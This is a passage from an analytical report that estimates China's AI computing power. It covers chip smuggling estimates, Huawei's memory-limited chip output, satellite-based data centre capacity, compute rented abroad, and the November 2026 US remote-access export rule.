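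Epoch AI keeps the 2024 ranges and widens the number of dealers to between 20 and 200 for 2025, when fewer reports gave a count. It also allows for much larger dealers between April and July 2025, when the US had barred the H20. The Financial Times reported that one seller, Gate of the Era, handled almost $400 million worth of chips in that period. Epoch AI then assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers and that companies bring in the rest for themselves, which raises the total by roughly a fifth.

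The width of the range is partly a modelling choice. If one sales figure is drawn for all dealers, the range becomes very wide because a high draw makes every dealer large. Drawing a separate figure for each dealer makes the range very narrow, since the high and low draws mostly cancel out. Epoch AI chose a middle option, in which sales vary from year to year across the whole market and also differ among dealers. This gives a median of about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

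### Blending the two

The blended estimate has a median of about 660,000 H100e and a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is this high because Epoch AI averages the individual draws from the two estimates, and both sets include some very high values. A weighted average of the two medians, 530,000 and 700,000, would be less than 615,000, because Epoch AI gives more weight to the diversion side.

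Averaging the two sides raises the median and narrows the likely range. Suppose each side has three equally likely results: 300,000, 600,000 and 1.5 million. Each side's median is 600,000, but the median of the averages across the nine equally likely pairs is 900,000, because one high result is enough to pull up a pair's average. The chance of the highest result falls from one in three to one in nine, because both sides have to produce it.

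The narrower range is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are largely unrelated. Five of the twelve alleged cases appear on both lists, and both estimates use some of the same journalism. Picking each result from one estimate or the other would have kept the range about as wide as the originals. The lower bound of 290,000 is therefore less certain than it looks. Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000, but the diversion estimate on its own leaves a fair chance that it doesn't.

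The overlap between the diversion cases and reporters' findings could, in principle, help measure the detection rate. If the cases included a quarter of the chips that reporters had independently found on sale in China, they would probably include about a quarter of all smuggled chips. The Financial Times found sales of more than $1 billion during the H20 ban, or about 44,000 H100e by Epoch AI's conversion, and Supermicro servers were popular with the dealers. But nobody can tell which of those servers came through the scheme in the indictment. Reporters and investigators also follow each other's leads, so their searches aren't fully independent.

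### Three estimates with shared inputs

The three published estimates are not far apart, especially given their ranges. The table uses Epoch AI's conversion of the CNAS figure into H100e.

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | about 140,000 (17,000–772,000) | CNAS's figure | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 140,000 | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
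| Chips, 2025 | none | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100e, 2025 | none | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| H100e through 2025 | none | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's estimate of the number of chips smuggled in 2025 is 30% higher than ChinaTalk's. Epoch AI also assumes that a larger share of them, about half, were the faster Blackwells, so its capacity estimate is 54% higher.

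The three estimates share data and assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and used a similar simulation for 2025. It also treated every chip in the CNAS estimate as a full H100e, although Epoch AI estimates that about a third of them were A100s. The resale part of Epoch AI's estimate uses the CNAS ranges for dealers and sales. If the typical dealer sold half as many chips as CNAS assumed, all three totals would be too high for the same reason.

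The estimates also share the Supermicro indictment as an input. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 was 240,000 H100e before news of the indictment led Aqib Zakaria to raise his lower bound, and the median rose by 30%. The diversion side of Epoch AI's estimate is the most independent part of the three estimates because it doesn't require a count of dealers, though it does require a detection rate.

The cases that have since become public also differ from what CNAS expected. Its model included a second route, in which one to ten cloud companies acting as fronts each ordered 10,000 to 100,000 chips and diverted 40 to 99% of them. IAPS's *AI chip smuggling into China* similarly distinguishes many small shell companies from a few large cloud fronts. CNAS gave a 75% chance that only the small-scale route was in use in 2024, a 20% chance that both were, and a 5% chance that the whole framework was wrong.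 Supermicro's alleged buyer and Megaspeed, if the allegations are true, look much more like the second route. Either smugglers changed their methods as orders grew, or CNAS gave too little weight to large buyers in its 2024 estimate.

Online listings are a rough check on the 2024 figure. The CNAS researchers found 132 listings on three Chinese marketplaces, 57 for servers and 75 for individual cards. Sellers who stated their stock claimed an average of about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. Applying those averages to every listing gives nearly 100,000 chips. But this is an estimate of the stock on offer in December 2024, not of a year's sales, and sellers can exaggerate their stock or advertise chips they don't have.

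Estimates of smuggling appear to have risen since 2023. CNAS (2023) estimated that, in the best case for smugglers, about 4% of the world's AI chips could be smuggled to China in 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate is now about 3% of the world's accumulated computing power, a slightly different measure. The smuggling estimates may already include some of the servers missing from Malaysia's export figures.

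### How much computing power does China have?

Smuggled chips are one of four parts of ChinaTalk's total for China:

| Source of computing power | Median (H100e) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips used remotely in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
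| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Nearly half of the capacity bought legally consists of H20s, and another quarter consists of H800s.

The total's range runs from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends. Zakaria calls it a 90% range, but the total would reach either end only if all four parts were near the same extreme. If the errors were unrelated, the usual rule for combining them would give a range of roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million. The wider range may still be sensible, because the ranges for smuggling and rented chips are largely judgement. Replacing ChinaTalk's smuggling figure with Epoch AI's would raise the total by only about 7%, much less than the uncertainty about rented chips.

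In a demand-side estimate for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino adds up China's use of chips for chatbots, business customers, video generation, surveillance and other purposes, and concludes that these keep about 237,000 H100e running continuously. He assumes that chips serving users are busy about 55% of the time, so China needs about 431,000 H100e for inference. He estimates that training takes 298 million H100e-hours a year. A chip in a training cluster supplies about 2,336 useful hours a year, so training requires another 128,000 H100e. This brings the minimum China needs to about 558,000 H100e.

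Corvino estimates China's total chip stock by dividing this minimum by 20%, his guess at the share of chips in operation at a given moment. This gives 2.8 million H100e. The total would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%. The count of workloads provides no reason to prefer 20% to either of these, so the match with Zakaria's figure depends on that guess.

The final division also seems to count idle time twice. Corvino divides 558,000 by 20%, which he defines as the share of chips "doing anything at a given moment", but the 558,000 already includes chips waiting for requests and training chips between runs. The number of active chips is about 271,000 H100e, made up of 237,000 for inference and an average of 34,000 for training over the year. Dividing that by 20% gives about 1.4 million, half of his published total. His total holds if 20% means the share of chips assigned to any work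 at all, but then four-fifths of China's chips would be in transit, in reserve or otherwise out of service.

The count of workloads could also be far too low. A ChinaTalk reader pointed out that, according to a Chinese government office, the country processes 140 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) a day. At Corvino's rate of 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, that would take 7.3 million H100e running continuously, about 30 times his figure for all inference. Much of the official total may come from small models, which need far less computing per token. Even so, the gap suggests that the conversion from tokens to chips is very uncertain.

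China's official statistics provide a more useful comparison for the supply side. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, reports that the country had 1.88 million petaflops of AI computing capacity at 16-bit precision at the end of March 2026. An H100 performs about 0.99 petaflops (0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) at that precision, so the total is equivalent to about 1.9 million H100s. A government speech cited by another ChinaTalk reader gives 1.59 million petaflops for the end of 2025, equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s.

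That figure should not include chips rented abroad. Excluding those, Zakaria's total is 1.8 million H100e if smuggled chips are counted and 1.4 million if they aren't. The official figure lies between the two, so it supports the general size of his estimate but can't show how many smuggled chips China has. Its usefulness also depends on whether Chinese operators report banned American chips and how they rate their older chips. The government may have better information than it publishes, since CGTN says a national monitoring platform is already connected to nearly three-quarters of the capacity.

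### Why China's share is 5%, 10% or 14%

Published figures for China's share of the world's AI computing power differ by a factor of nearly three, mostly because they include different chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives just over 5% at the end of 2025. This covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that customers in mainland China own, but not smuggled chips, chips rented abroad or those from smaller Chinese makers. Adding these, with ChinaTalk's figures for the last two, closes most of the gap:

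| Chips included | H100e | Share of 20 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Legally bought from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei | 1.0 million | 5% |
| Also smuggled chips, at Epoch AI's median | 1.7 million | 8% |
| Also chips from smaller Chinese makers | 1.9 million | 9% |
| Also chips rented abroad | 2.9 million | 14% |

The 5% figure is out of date because Epoch AI added smuggled chips to its ownership data on 30 April 2026. Two weeks earlier, Epoch had also corrected an error that had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, but that correction alone would raise a 5% share to only about 5.3%.

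Epoch AI's customs-based estimate of 10% includes chips made in China but not those rented abroad, and it counts smuggled chips only if they can be detected in customs records. As expected from this coverage, the estimate is higher than the ownership figure and lower than ChinaTalk's 14%.

The Federal Reserve (2025) also puts China's share at 14%, but the match is a coincidence. Its figure covers large AI computing clusters that researchers had identified by July 2025, and it doesn't add chips rented abroad. The data come from Epoch AI, whose own figure for May 2025 was 15%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* also gives 15%. All three figures come from versions of one dataset, so they don't confirm one another.

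That dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, so China's share of it depends on whether researchers find Chinese clusters as easily as others. If they had found 20% of the capacity elsewhere but only 10% of China's, an observed share of 15% would mean a true share of about 26%. If the two rates were reversed, the true share would be about 8%. The Federal Reserve treats the Chinese data as a lower bound, so the dataset is more likely to understate China's share than to overstate it.

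## What can be counted when a country makes its own chips?

Chips made in China account for about a third of ChinaTalk's estimate of the country's computing power, but they don't appear in import records as finished chips. Analysts can instead add up the materials that go into the chips and calculate how many chips those materials could make. They can also find the buildings where the chips run, estimate how much power the computers draw, and divide that by the power each chip needs.

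### From wafers and memory to chips

The main inputs are processor dies, packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which comes in stacks of memory dies. A factory can't finish more chips than its scarcest input allows, so even an accurate count of another input can greatly overstate how many chips it made.

In September 2025 SemiAnalysis forecast that making millions of dies a month for Huawei's Ascend chips would take at most 20,000 wafers a month from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. That is less than half of SMIC's advanced capacity. Even one million dies a month would be enough for 6 million two-die chips a year. But Epoch AI estimates in a September 2026 report by Venkat Somala that Huawei will make only 1.5 million chips in 2026 because it is short of memory. Packaging and memory also limited AI chip production outside China in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

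Somala's estimate of Huawei's leftover memory illustrates the method. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before US controls on memory took effect around the end of 2024. He assumes that 80% went to Huawei and that 80% of chips survive packaging. The packaging rate matters because a failed attempt destroys the memory along with the processor. Huawei's 910B chip uses four stacks and its 910C uses eight.

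| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's share of the stockpile | 13 million × 0.8 | 10.4 million stacks |
| Used for 300,000 910Bs | 300,000 × 4 ÷ 0.8 | 1.5 million stacks |
| Used for 610,000 910Cs | 610,000 × 8 ÷ 0.8 | 6.1 million stacks |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 10.4 − 1.5 − 6.1 | 2.8 million stacks |
| 910Cs that Huawei can still make | 2.8 million ÷ 8 × 0.8 | 280,000 chips |

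The estimate depends heavily on the assumptions because it is a small difference between two large numbers. A packaging yield of 70% would leave enough stacks for 150,000 chips, and a yield of 90% would leave enough for 410,000. If the stockpile had been 10 million stacks instead of 13 million, Huawei could make only 40,000 chips.

Estimates from wafers also depend on yield, which depends heavily on die size because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Somala calculates that a process in which 70% of the 137 mm² phone chips work would produce only 12% working dies at 800 mm². Huawei cut its dies from about 665 mm² in the 910C to 400 mm² in the newer Ascend 950. At the same defect rate, a wafer would give about 14 good dies of the larger size or 50 of the smaller.

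Timing can cause an error of similar size. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, devoted about 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 and should reach 30,000 by the end of 2026. Somala allows five months from the start of a memory wafer to a finished chip, so most of that growth comes too late for chips finished in 2026. If capacity grows steadily, the wafers started in time for those chips average about 9,000 a month. An analyst who used the year-end figure would overestimate that year's supply by a factor of more than three.

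These errors are smaller when manufacturers publish detailed accounts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-components database divides TSMC's revenue from its most advanced wafers by an assumed price, and the results for 2025 are 4 to 13% above SemiAnalysis's estimates. But the database covers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, not Huawei.

Factory equipment gives the earliest and loosest limit on chip output. China still imports much of this equipment, so it can appear in customs records even though the chips it makes don't. Besi, a Dutch maker of machines that bond dies together, reported that China's share of its sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Those machines could help make future Huawei chips, but Chinese memory makers use the same technique, and the sales figures don't separate the two uses.

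### The dies TSMC made for Huawei

Many of the dies in Huawei's nominally Chinese chips came from Taiwan. SemiAnalysis estimates that TSMC supplied 2.9 million dies, enough for 800,000 910Bs with one die each and 1.05 million 910Cs with two. Epoch AI says Huawei bought roughly $500 million worth of wafers in 2024 through Sophgo, which Epoch describes as a shell company.

The two figures are reasonably consistent. They imply about $170 per die, and a wafer has room for about 80 dies of the 910C's size. If 60 of them worked, TSMC would have charged about $10,300 per wafer, compared with the $17,500 that Epoch AI assumes for TSMC's newer 5-nanometre wafers.

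TSMC therefore recorded the sale under the wrong customer's name. A count of its sales to Huawei would have missed all of these dies, and a count of all its wafers would have attributed them to another company. The case also makes it harder to separate imported chips from domestic ones, because a teardown of the 910C found TSMC dies and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. An analyst who counted imported dies as AI chips and then added Huawei's production would count the same dies twice.

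SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to use up its TSMC dies by about the middle of 2026. After that, Huawei's output will depend much more on SMIC, and a foreign manufacturer's order book will be less useful for estimating it.

### Huawei's output in 2026

Somala bases his estimate for 2026 on the memory available for each chip model. The last column here counts each Ascend 950 as half an H100 and each 910C as 0.76 of one, the ratio that Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* takes from Huawei's reports.

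| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | about 870,000 |

Epoch AI's own total for Huawei is 880,000 H100e. It expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in the same year, totaling 23 million H100e, so Huawei would make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, with less than 4% as much computing power. At the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, that percentage reaches 6%.

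The total of 1.5 million chips matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expects to ship, but this gives it less support than an independent estimate would, because half of Somala's total comes from another press report of Huawei's plans. His figures for smuggled memory, which he calls "highly speculative", are weaker still. He looked at two distributors of Samsung memory that allegedly sell to China, assumed their unusually high revenue came from smuggling, and converted it to gigabytes at an assumed price of $15 each. But without any smuggled memory, the total would fall by only about 230,000 chips, and Huawei's share would fall to just over 3%.

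Huawei's expected revenue fits the production estimate less well. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, which is $8,000 per chip if it sells 1.5 million. Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000 for the 950DT. Either Huawei's other models are much cheaper, or it keeps many chips for its own data centres, or the production estimate is too high.

Estimates of how many AI chips Huawei makes have already changed a lot, but the finding that Huawei is far behind Nvidia is much more reliable than any count of its chips. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, used 800,000 chips in 2025 as a "very aggressive" assumption, double the highest public estimate at the time. Epoch AI now gives 800,000 as its actual estimate for that year. For 2026, the think tank assumed 2 million chips and still put Huawei's computing power at about 4% of Nvidia's.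 To reach even 10%, Huawei would have to make more than two and a half times as many chips as Epoch AI expects.

Foreign memory makes a larger difference to the outlook. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI puts the figure at 1.4% in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028 when output is measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for much inference.

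### From a satellite image to a number of chips

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is the most detailed public example of working backward from buildings. In a study published by Epoch AI in November 2026, Ben Cottier estimated that it had 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, then the largest in the world.

The first step is to decide which buildings are running. AI data centres need large cooling units outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators and a substation. At Horinger, two of the three zones have enough cooling for AI. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), an image from March 2026 shows cooling towers at Building 4 but no water vapour above them, and a crane still over the roof. By 12 May, the fans showed the coloured smears that moving objects cause in satellite images, and cars were parked in front.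 The paper therefore counts the building as running from May, though it could have started several weeks earlier. By August, three buildings were running.

Next, the researchers estimate a data centre's electrical power from its cooling equipment. They count and measure the units and fans, then look up how much heat similar products remove. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database warns that the true cooling capacity could be half or double the model's figure. Where the researchers had reference values, the model's results were closer, at 77% to 118% of those values, but they had tuned the model on the same data. They expect 80% of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook one type of cooling for another and got an impossible 1.5 gigawatts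 for a single building.

Xataka reports a capacity of 286 megawatts for four buildings at Horinger, one of which was not yet running. The substation's 304 megawatts and the backup generators' 230 megawatts give that figure some support. Because computers may not use a building's full capacity, the researchers multiply by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the wider Horinger district. This gives about 217 megawatts for all four buildings, and Epoch AI's figure for the three that were running is 170. If Huawei had filled its own buildings completely, the estimate of their computing power would be almost a quarter too low.

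The images can't show which chips are inside, so Epoch AI infers them from its estimates of Huawei's sales, allowing for installation time, and arrives at about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. This is 1,500 watts per chip, including the rest of the server and other computing equipment. Together the chips provide 81,000 H100e. If the power estimate alone were off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the total could be anywhere from 58,000 to 113,000 H100e.

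The comparison with Colossus 2 depends heavily on the type of chip. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) gives the American site 946 megawatts and 1.1 million H100e in August. Horinger had 18% of that power but only 7% of the computing capacity, because the researchers assume that Huawei's chips do much less work per watt. With the same Nvidia chips as Colossus 2, Horinger would have about 200,000 H100e. Huawei has an obvious reason to use its own chips, so it is sound to assume that Horinger uses them. Colossus 2 has since grown to almost 1.5 million H100e, according to Epoch AI, which lowers Horinger's computing capacity to about 5.5% of Colossus 2's.

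The same assumption is much less certain at a larger site in the region. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates 123,000 H100e from 221 megawatts, assuming the site uses 910Cs, but says only that ByteDance "possibly" owns them. If the chips were the Nvidia models used at Colossus 2, the site would have about 260,000 H100e.

### The sites missing from the lists

A survey of buildings also has to find them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, an early attempt, identified more than 500 systems from public information between 2019 and 2025, but its dataset covered only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity. Companies had no duty to announce a cluster, and many of the 500 systems were small compared with the sites companies have built since.

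Epoch AI's newer database covers far fewer sites but much more computing power. In September 2026 it covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI capacity across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. By 3 December the estimate was 46%, with a 90% range of 30 to 79%. The range is wide partly because the researchers divide the capacity they have found by a world total based on their estimates of chip sales, and both figures are uncertain.

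The database still covers mostly American sites, where permits help fill the gaps in satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using images to check permits and company statements, neither of which is reliable alone. In China, researchers have fewer documents to compare. Data centres of less than 100 megawatts are easy to miss anywhere, and Amazon has built some large ones with no obvious cooling fans outside.

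### Checking the import-based counts

Both methods depend partly on trade records. About a third of the chips in Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei in 2026 contain foreign memory, so a mistake about smuggled or stockpiled parts also changes the count of "domestic" chips. At Horinger, the estimate of electrical power comes from the images, but the mix of chips comes from sales estimates. If the sales estimates are wrong about which chips are installed, an estimate based on counting buildings would repeat the error.

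Data centres can still show that a production estimate is too low. If Epoch AI has identified the chips correctly, Horinger and Ulanqab would hold about 270,000 910Cs between them, well within the 610,000 that Somala thinks Huawei had made by the end of 2025. Newer projects will be a harder test of the estimates. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, which is half of Epoch AI's estimate for all 950DTs made in 2026. Tom's Hardware relays one unnamed source's claim that the Chinese developer Z.ai has finished a one-gigawatt data centre with only Chinese chips and switched on part of it. At Horinger's ratio of computing power to electricity, a full gigawatt would mean about 476,000 H100e, more than half of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. If images showed the whole site running by early 2027, Huawei would probably have made more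 chips than Epoch AI thinks, unless other Chinese companies had supplied many of them.

A complete survey of China could also test the national total. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 1.8 million H100e, excluding chips rented abroad. Those chips would need about 1,500 megawatts even if they were all as efficient as Colossus 2, and 3,800 at Horinger's efficiency. If the survey found less than 1,500 megawatts in operation, then either ChinaTalk's total was too high or many of the chips were idle. Finding 3,000 would be compatible with the total, but an analyst still could not tell how many of the chips came from Huawei and how many from smugglers.

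## Who uses the chips, and from where?

Even a complete survey of data centres in China would miss the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Finding those chips takes different evidence, because customs records and company accounts mostly show where a chip went or who bought it, not who rents it.

### Location, owner, operator and user

Suppose an American cloud company owns servers in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. A Singaporean company runs the building, and a Chinese developer rents the servers to train a model. Malaysian customs records the chips as imports. Nvidia may attribute the sale to the United States in its accounts. The building's permits are in the Singaporean company's name. All of these records are correct, but none of them shows that a Chinese developer is using the chips.

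The operator usually has the best evidence of who uses the chips, because its systems log which customer used which machines and for how long. But a company that supplies only the building and electricity may know little more than how much power its tenant draws. Even an operator with full logs knows its customer by the name on the contract, which could belong to a subsidiary or reseller.

Chips inside China can also have users elsewhere. When the US allowed sales of faster chips to China in January 2026, it made the buyers responsible for screening their own customers. The rule, published in the Federal Register, requires checks that prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

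### What an ownership estimate rests on

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, an online explorer, estimates how many of the world's AI chips belong to each large company. It divides the chips in Epoch AI's sales count among their buyers. It assigns Google's and Amazon's own chips to those companies, and all of Huawei's Ascend chips to Chinese customers. Nvidia's chips are harder to divide because the company has many customers and rarely discloses how much each one buys.

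Nvidia says that large cloud companies account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI splits that revenue among them using financial analysts' estimates, then checks the result against what each company spends on buildings and equipment. In Nvidia's statements, Epoch AI takes "large cloud service providers" to exclude Meta and "hyperscalers" to include it, which changes the group's share by roughly ten percentage points.

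Analysts' estimates can also differ considerably from companies' own figures. The research firm Omdia estimated that Meta bought 224,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips in 2024, but Meta had said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000. Meta did not confirm whether it reached that number, so either figure could be closer to the actual total.

For China, the researchers rely mainly on Nvidia's sales of the chips it designed for the Chinese market, the H20, H800 and A800. These sales are good evidence that a chip's owner is Chinese, but they don't show when a Chinese company rents an ordinary H100 in Malaysia.

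Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them. By this measure OpenAI and Anthropic have very little computing power, although they are among the world's largest users of it. OpenAI rents mostly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. Google's total covers the chips it uses to train Gemini, those it uses for search and advertising, and those it rents to others. Epoch AI says it is unclear which of these uses is the largest.

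The explorer's figure for China at the end of 2025, just over 5%, was about 1 million H100e. ChinaTalk estimates that by November 2026 Chinese companies were renting about 1.2 million H100e in other countries. An analyst who assumed that Chinese companies use only the chips they own would therefore miss more computing power than the explorer's figure includes.

### Training data in suitcases

In June 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers from a Chinese company had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March with suitcases of hard drives holding data for training an AI model. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. The engineers loaded the data onto the servers and planned to take the finished model back to China. The shipping records for those chips could all have been accurate without showing that a Chinese company was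 using them.

If each server held eight chips, the company was using about 2,400. Malaysia's customs figures would correctly show them entering the country, and an inspector who counted them in the data centre would find them all. But anyone who used those records to compare training capacity would count the chips towards Malaysia's total instead of China's. The finished model is a file, so it would not appear in trade statistics.

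Remote customers normally send their data and instructions over a network, and carry hard drives to the data centre mainly when there is too much data to send quickly. According to the Journal, the company had also registered a firm in Malaysia to rent the servers, so even the data centre's customer list might not have shown a Chinese name.

Many companies believed that this kind of rental was lawful. According to *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale's account of the rule that BIS later issued, BIS had advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside the export rules because the provider sent the user no goods, software or technology.

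Lawful rental could also explain some of Southeast Asia's chip imports. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand rose in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand as data centres there began selling computing power to Chinese customers. A surge like the one in Taiwan's exports to Malaysia in 2025 could therefore add to the computing power available to Chinese companies without any smuggling.

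### How much do Chinese companies rent?

The 1.2 million H100e in ChinaTalk's November estimate is about as much computing power as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. It is roughly a fifth of the computing power available to Chinese companies, and about a third of what they could use to train the most advanced models. The second share is higher because rented chips tend to be in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. ChinaTalk calls the numbers "illustrative, not gospel".

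In April, ChinaTalk estimated that about 1 million of 2.8 million H100e were rented, or more than a third. The lower share comes from a new model of China's computing power. If 1.2 million is now a fifth, the total must be about 6 million. The estimate of rented chips therefore rose slightly, while the estimate of everything else rose from about 1.8 million to about 4.8 million.

Much of that increase probably comes from the estimation model rather than from new chips. Huawei's expected output for all of 2026 is about 870,000 H100e, less than a third of the extra 3 million, though smuggling and other Chinese manufacturers would have added more. The fall from a third to a fifth is therefore not evidence that Chinese companies were giving up rented chips.

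The new figures also suggest that the April estimate of rented chips was too high. ChinaTalk counts about 700,000 H100e of capacity added between January and October 2026 at sites that probably have Chinese tenants, in Johor and on Batam, an Indonesian island near Singapore. If all of that is part of the 1.2 million, Chinese companies were renting only about 500,000 H100e at the start of the year. That is half the April estimate and slightly below its range.

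ChinaTalk takes the capacity of foreign data centres from Epoch AI's database and infers who their tenants are. Three data centres in Johor account for about 94% of the capacity at the sites it links to Chinese tenants. DayOne runs two of them and Bridge Data Centres runs the third. Most of the remaining capacity is at an Oracle site on Batam. DayOne says 69% of its revenue comes from a global technology company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk thinks this is probably ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

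That identification is plausible, but the customer's 69% share of DayOne's revenue may differ from its share of the AI chips in DayOne's buildings. The customer may also rent ordinary servers, and other tenants may use a larger or smaller share of the chips at the Johor sites. If Chinese companies used only 69% of the 700,000 H100e, the addition would be about 480,000 H100e.

Electricity provides another rough check. ChinaTalk cites a SemiAnalysis forecast, made before the new rule, that China's largest cloud companies would double the data center capacity they lease abroad to nearly 4 gigawatts by 2029. That implies almost 2 gigawatts now, enough for about 2.3 million H100e at Colossus 2's efficiency. The actual number could be lower, because the forecast may include ordinary servers and buildings that are not yet full, and older chips need more power for the same work. The forecast is consistent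 with 1.2 million H100e, but also with a considerably larger figure.

Finished models offer some evidence of which chips were used to train them. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, has argued that six leading models from four Chinese developers show signs of training on Blackwell chips. Chinese companies could not buy those chips legally, so if he is right, the developers must have rented or smuggled them, though the models don't show which.

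Tenants can also change without any chips moving. In early November 2026, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials expressed concern. Anyone who had counted those chips as Chinese capacity would have had to remove them from the count, although no customs record would have changed.

### The chips that ByteDance and Alibaba asked for

ByteDance and Alibaba also applied for 1.12 million Nvidia H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee licensing data reported by ChinaTalk. BIS returned all the applications without action, so it neither approved nor formally refused them.

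The companies needed licences because the rules on owning chips depend on where a company is headquartered. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance from 31 May 2026 confirming that the 2023 licence requirement covers a Chinese company's subsidiaries wherever they are. A Malaysian subsidiary of ByteDance therefore needed a licence to receive an H200, although many lawyers thought at the time that it could rent one without a licence.

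The applications are strong evidence of demand. In H100e, the request was nearly as large as ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute Chinese companies were renting abroad. It may overstate what the two companies needed, since an applicant that expects a partial approval has a reason to ask for more. The applications also show that the two companies wanted American chips outside China even while the US was approving H200 sales to customers inside China.

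But the applications add nothing to an estimate of the chips either company has. Even approved licences had led to few deliveries by mid-year. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* says that none of the H200s cleared for China had arrived by May, and that in July a Commerce official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

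BIS released its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre abroad that gives certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million TPP of computing power. That is about 750 H100s, less than a third of what the 300 servers in the Journal's case would provide if they held H100s. WilmerHale notes that an earlier rule, which the government never enforced, would have exempted small orders from licensing and set the limit for them at more than twice this threshold.

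The limit applies to one data centre or to several that work as a single pool, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), another law firm's summary. A customer therefore can't avoid it by splitting one large cluster between two connected buildings. But on that wording, ten unconnected data centres could apparently each provide the same Chinese company with 700 H100s without a licence. Those 7,000 chips would still be useful for inference.

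The rule covers any company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries, including China, Russia and Iran. A Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba is therefore treated as Chinese. BIS also covers computing power that reaches such a company indirectly. If a Japanese firm rents the chips and trains a model for a Chinese company, the exporter may still need a licence.

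BIS expects exporters to find out who a data centre's customers are. They must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including whether people or companies in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control any of them. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that "knowledge" of a forbidden use includes being aware that it is highly probable. A data centre that can't or won't answer is a warning sign, and BIS will presume that an exporter who ships anyway knew about the forbidden use.

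Unlike most export controls, the rule also applies to chips that arrived long ago. BIS treats switching chips to a forbidden use as a new transfer, so a data centre that starts renting its existing chips to a Chinese company may need a licence even though the chips don't move. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that data centres already serving these customers above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, or until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue.

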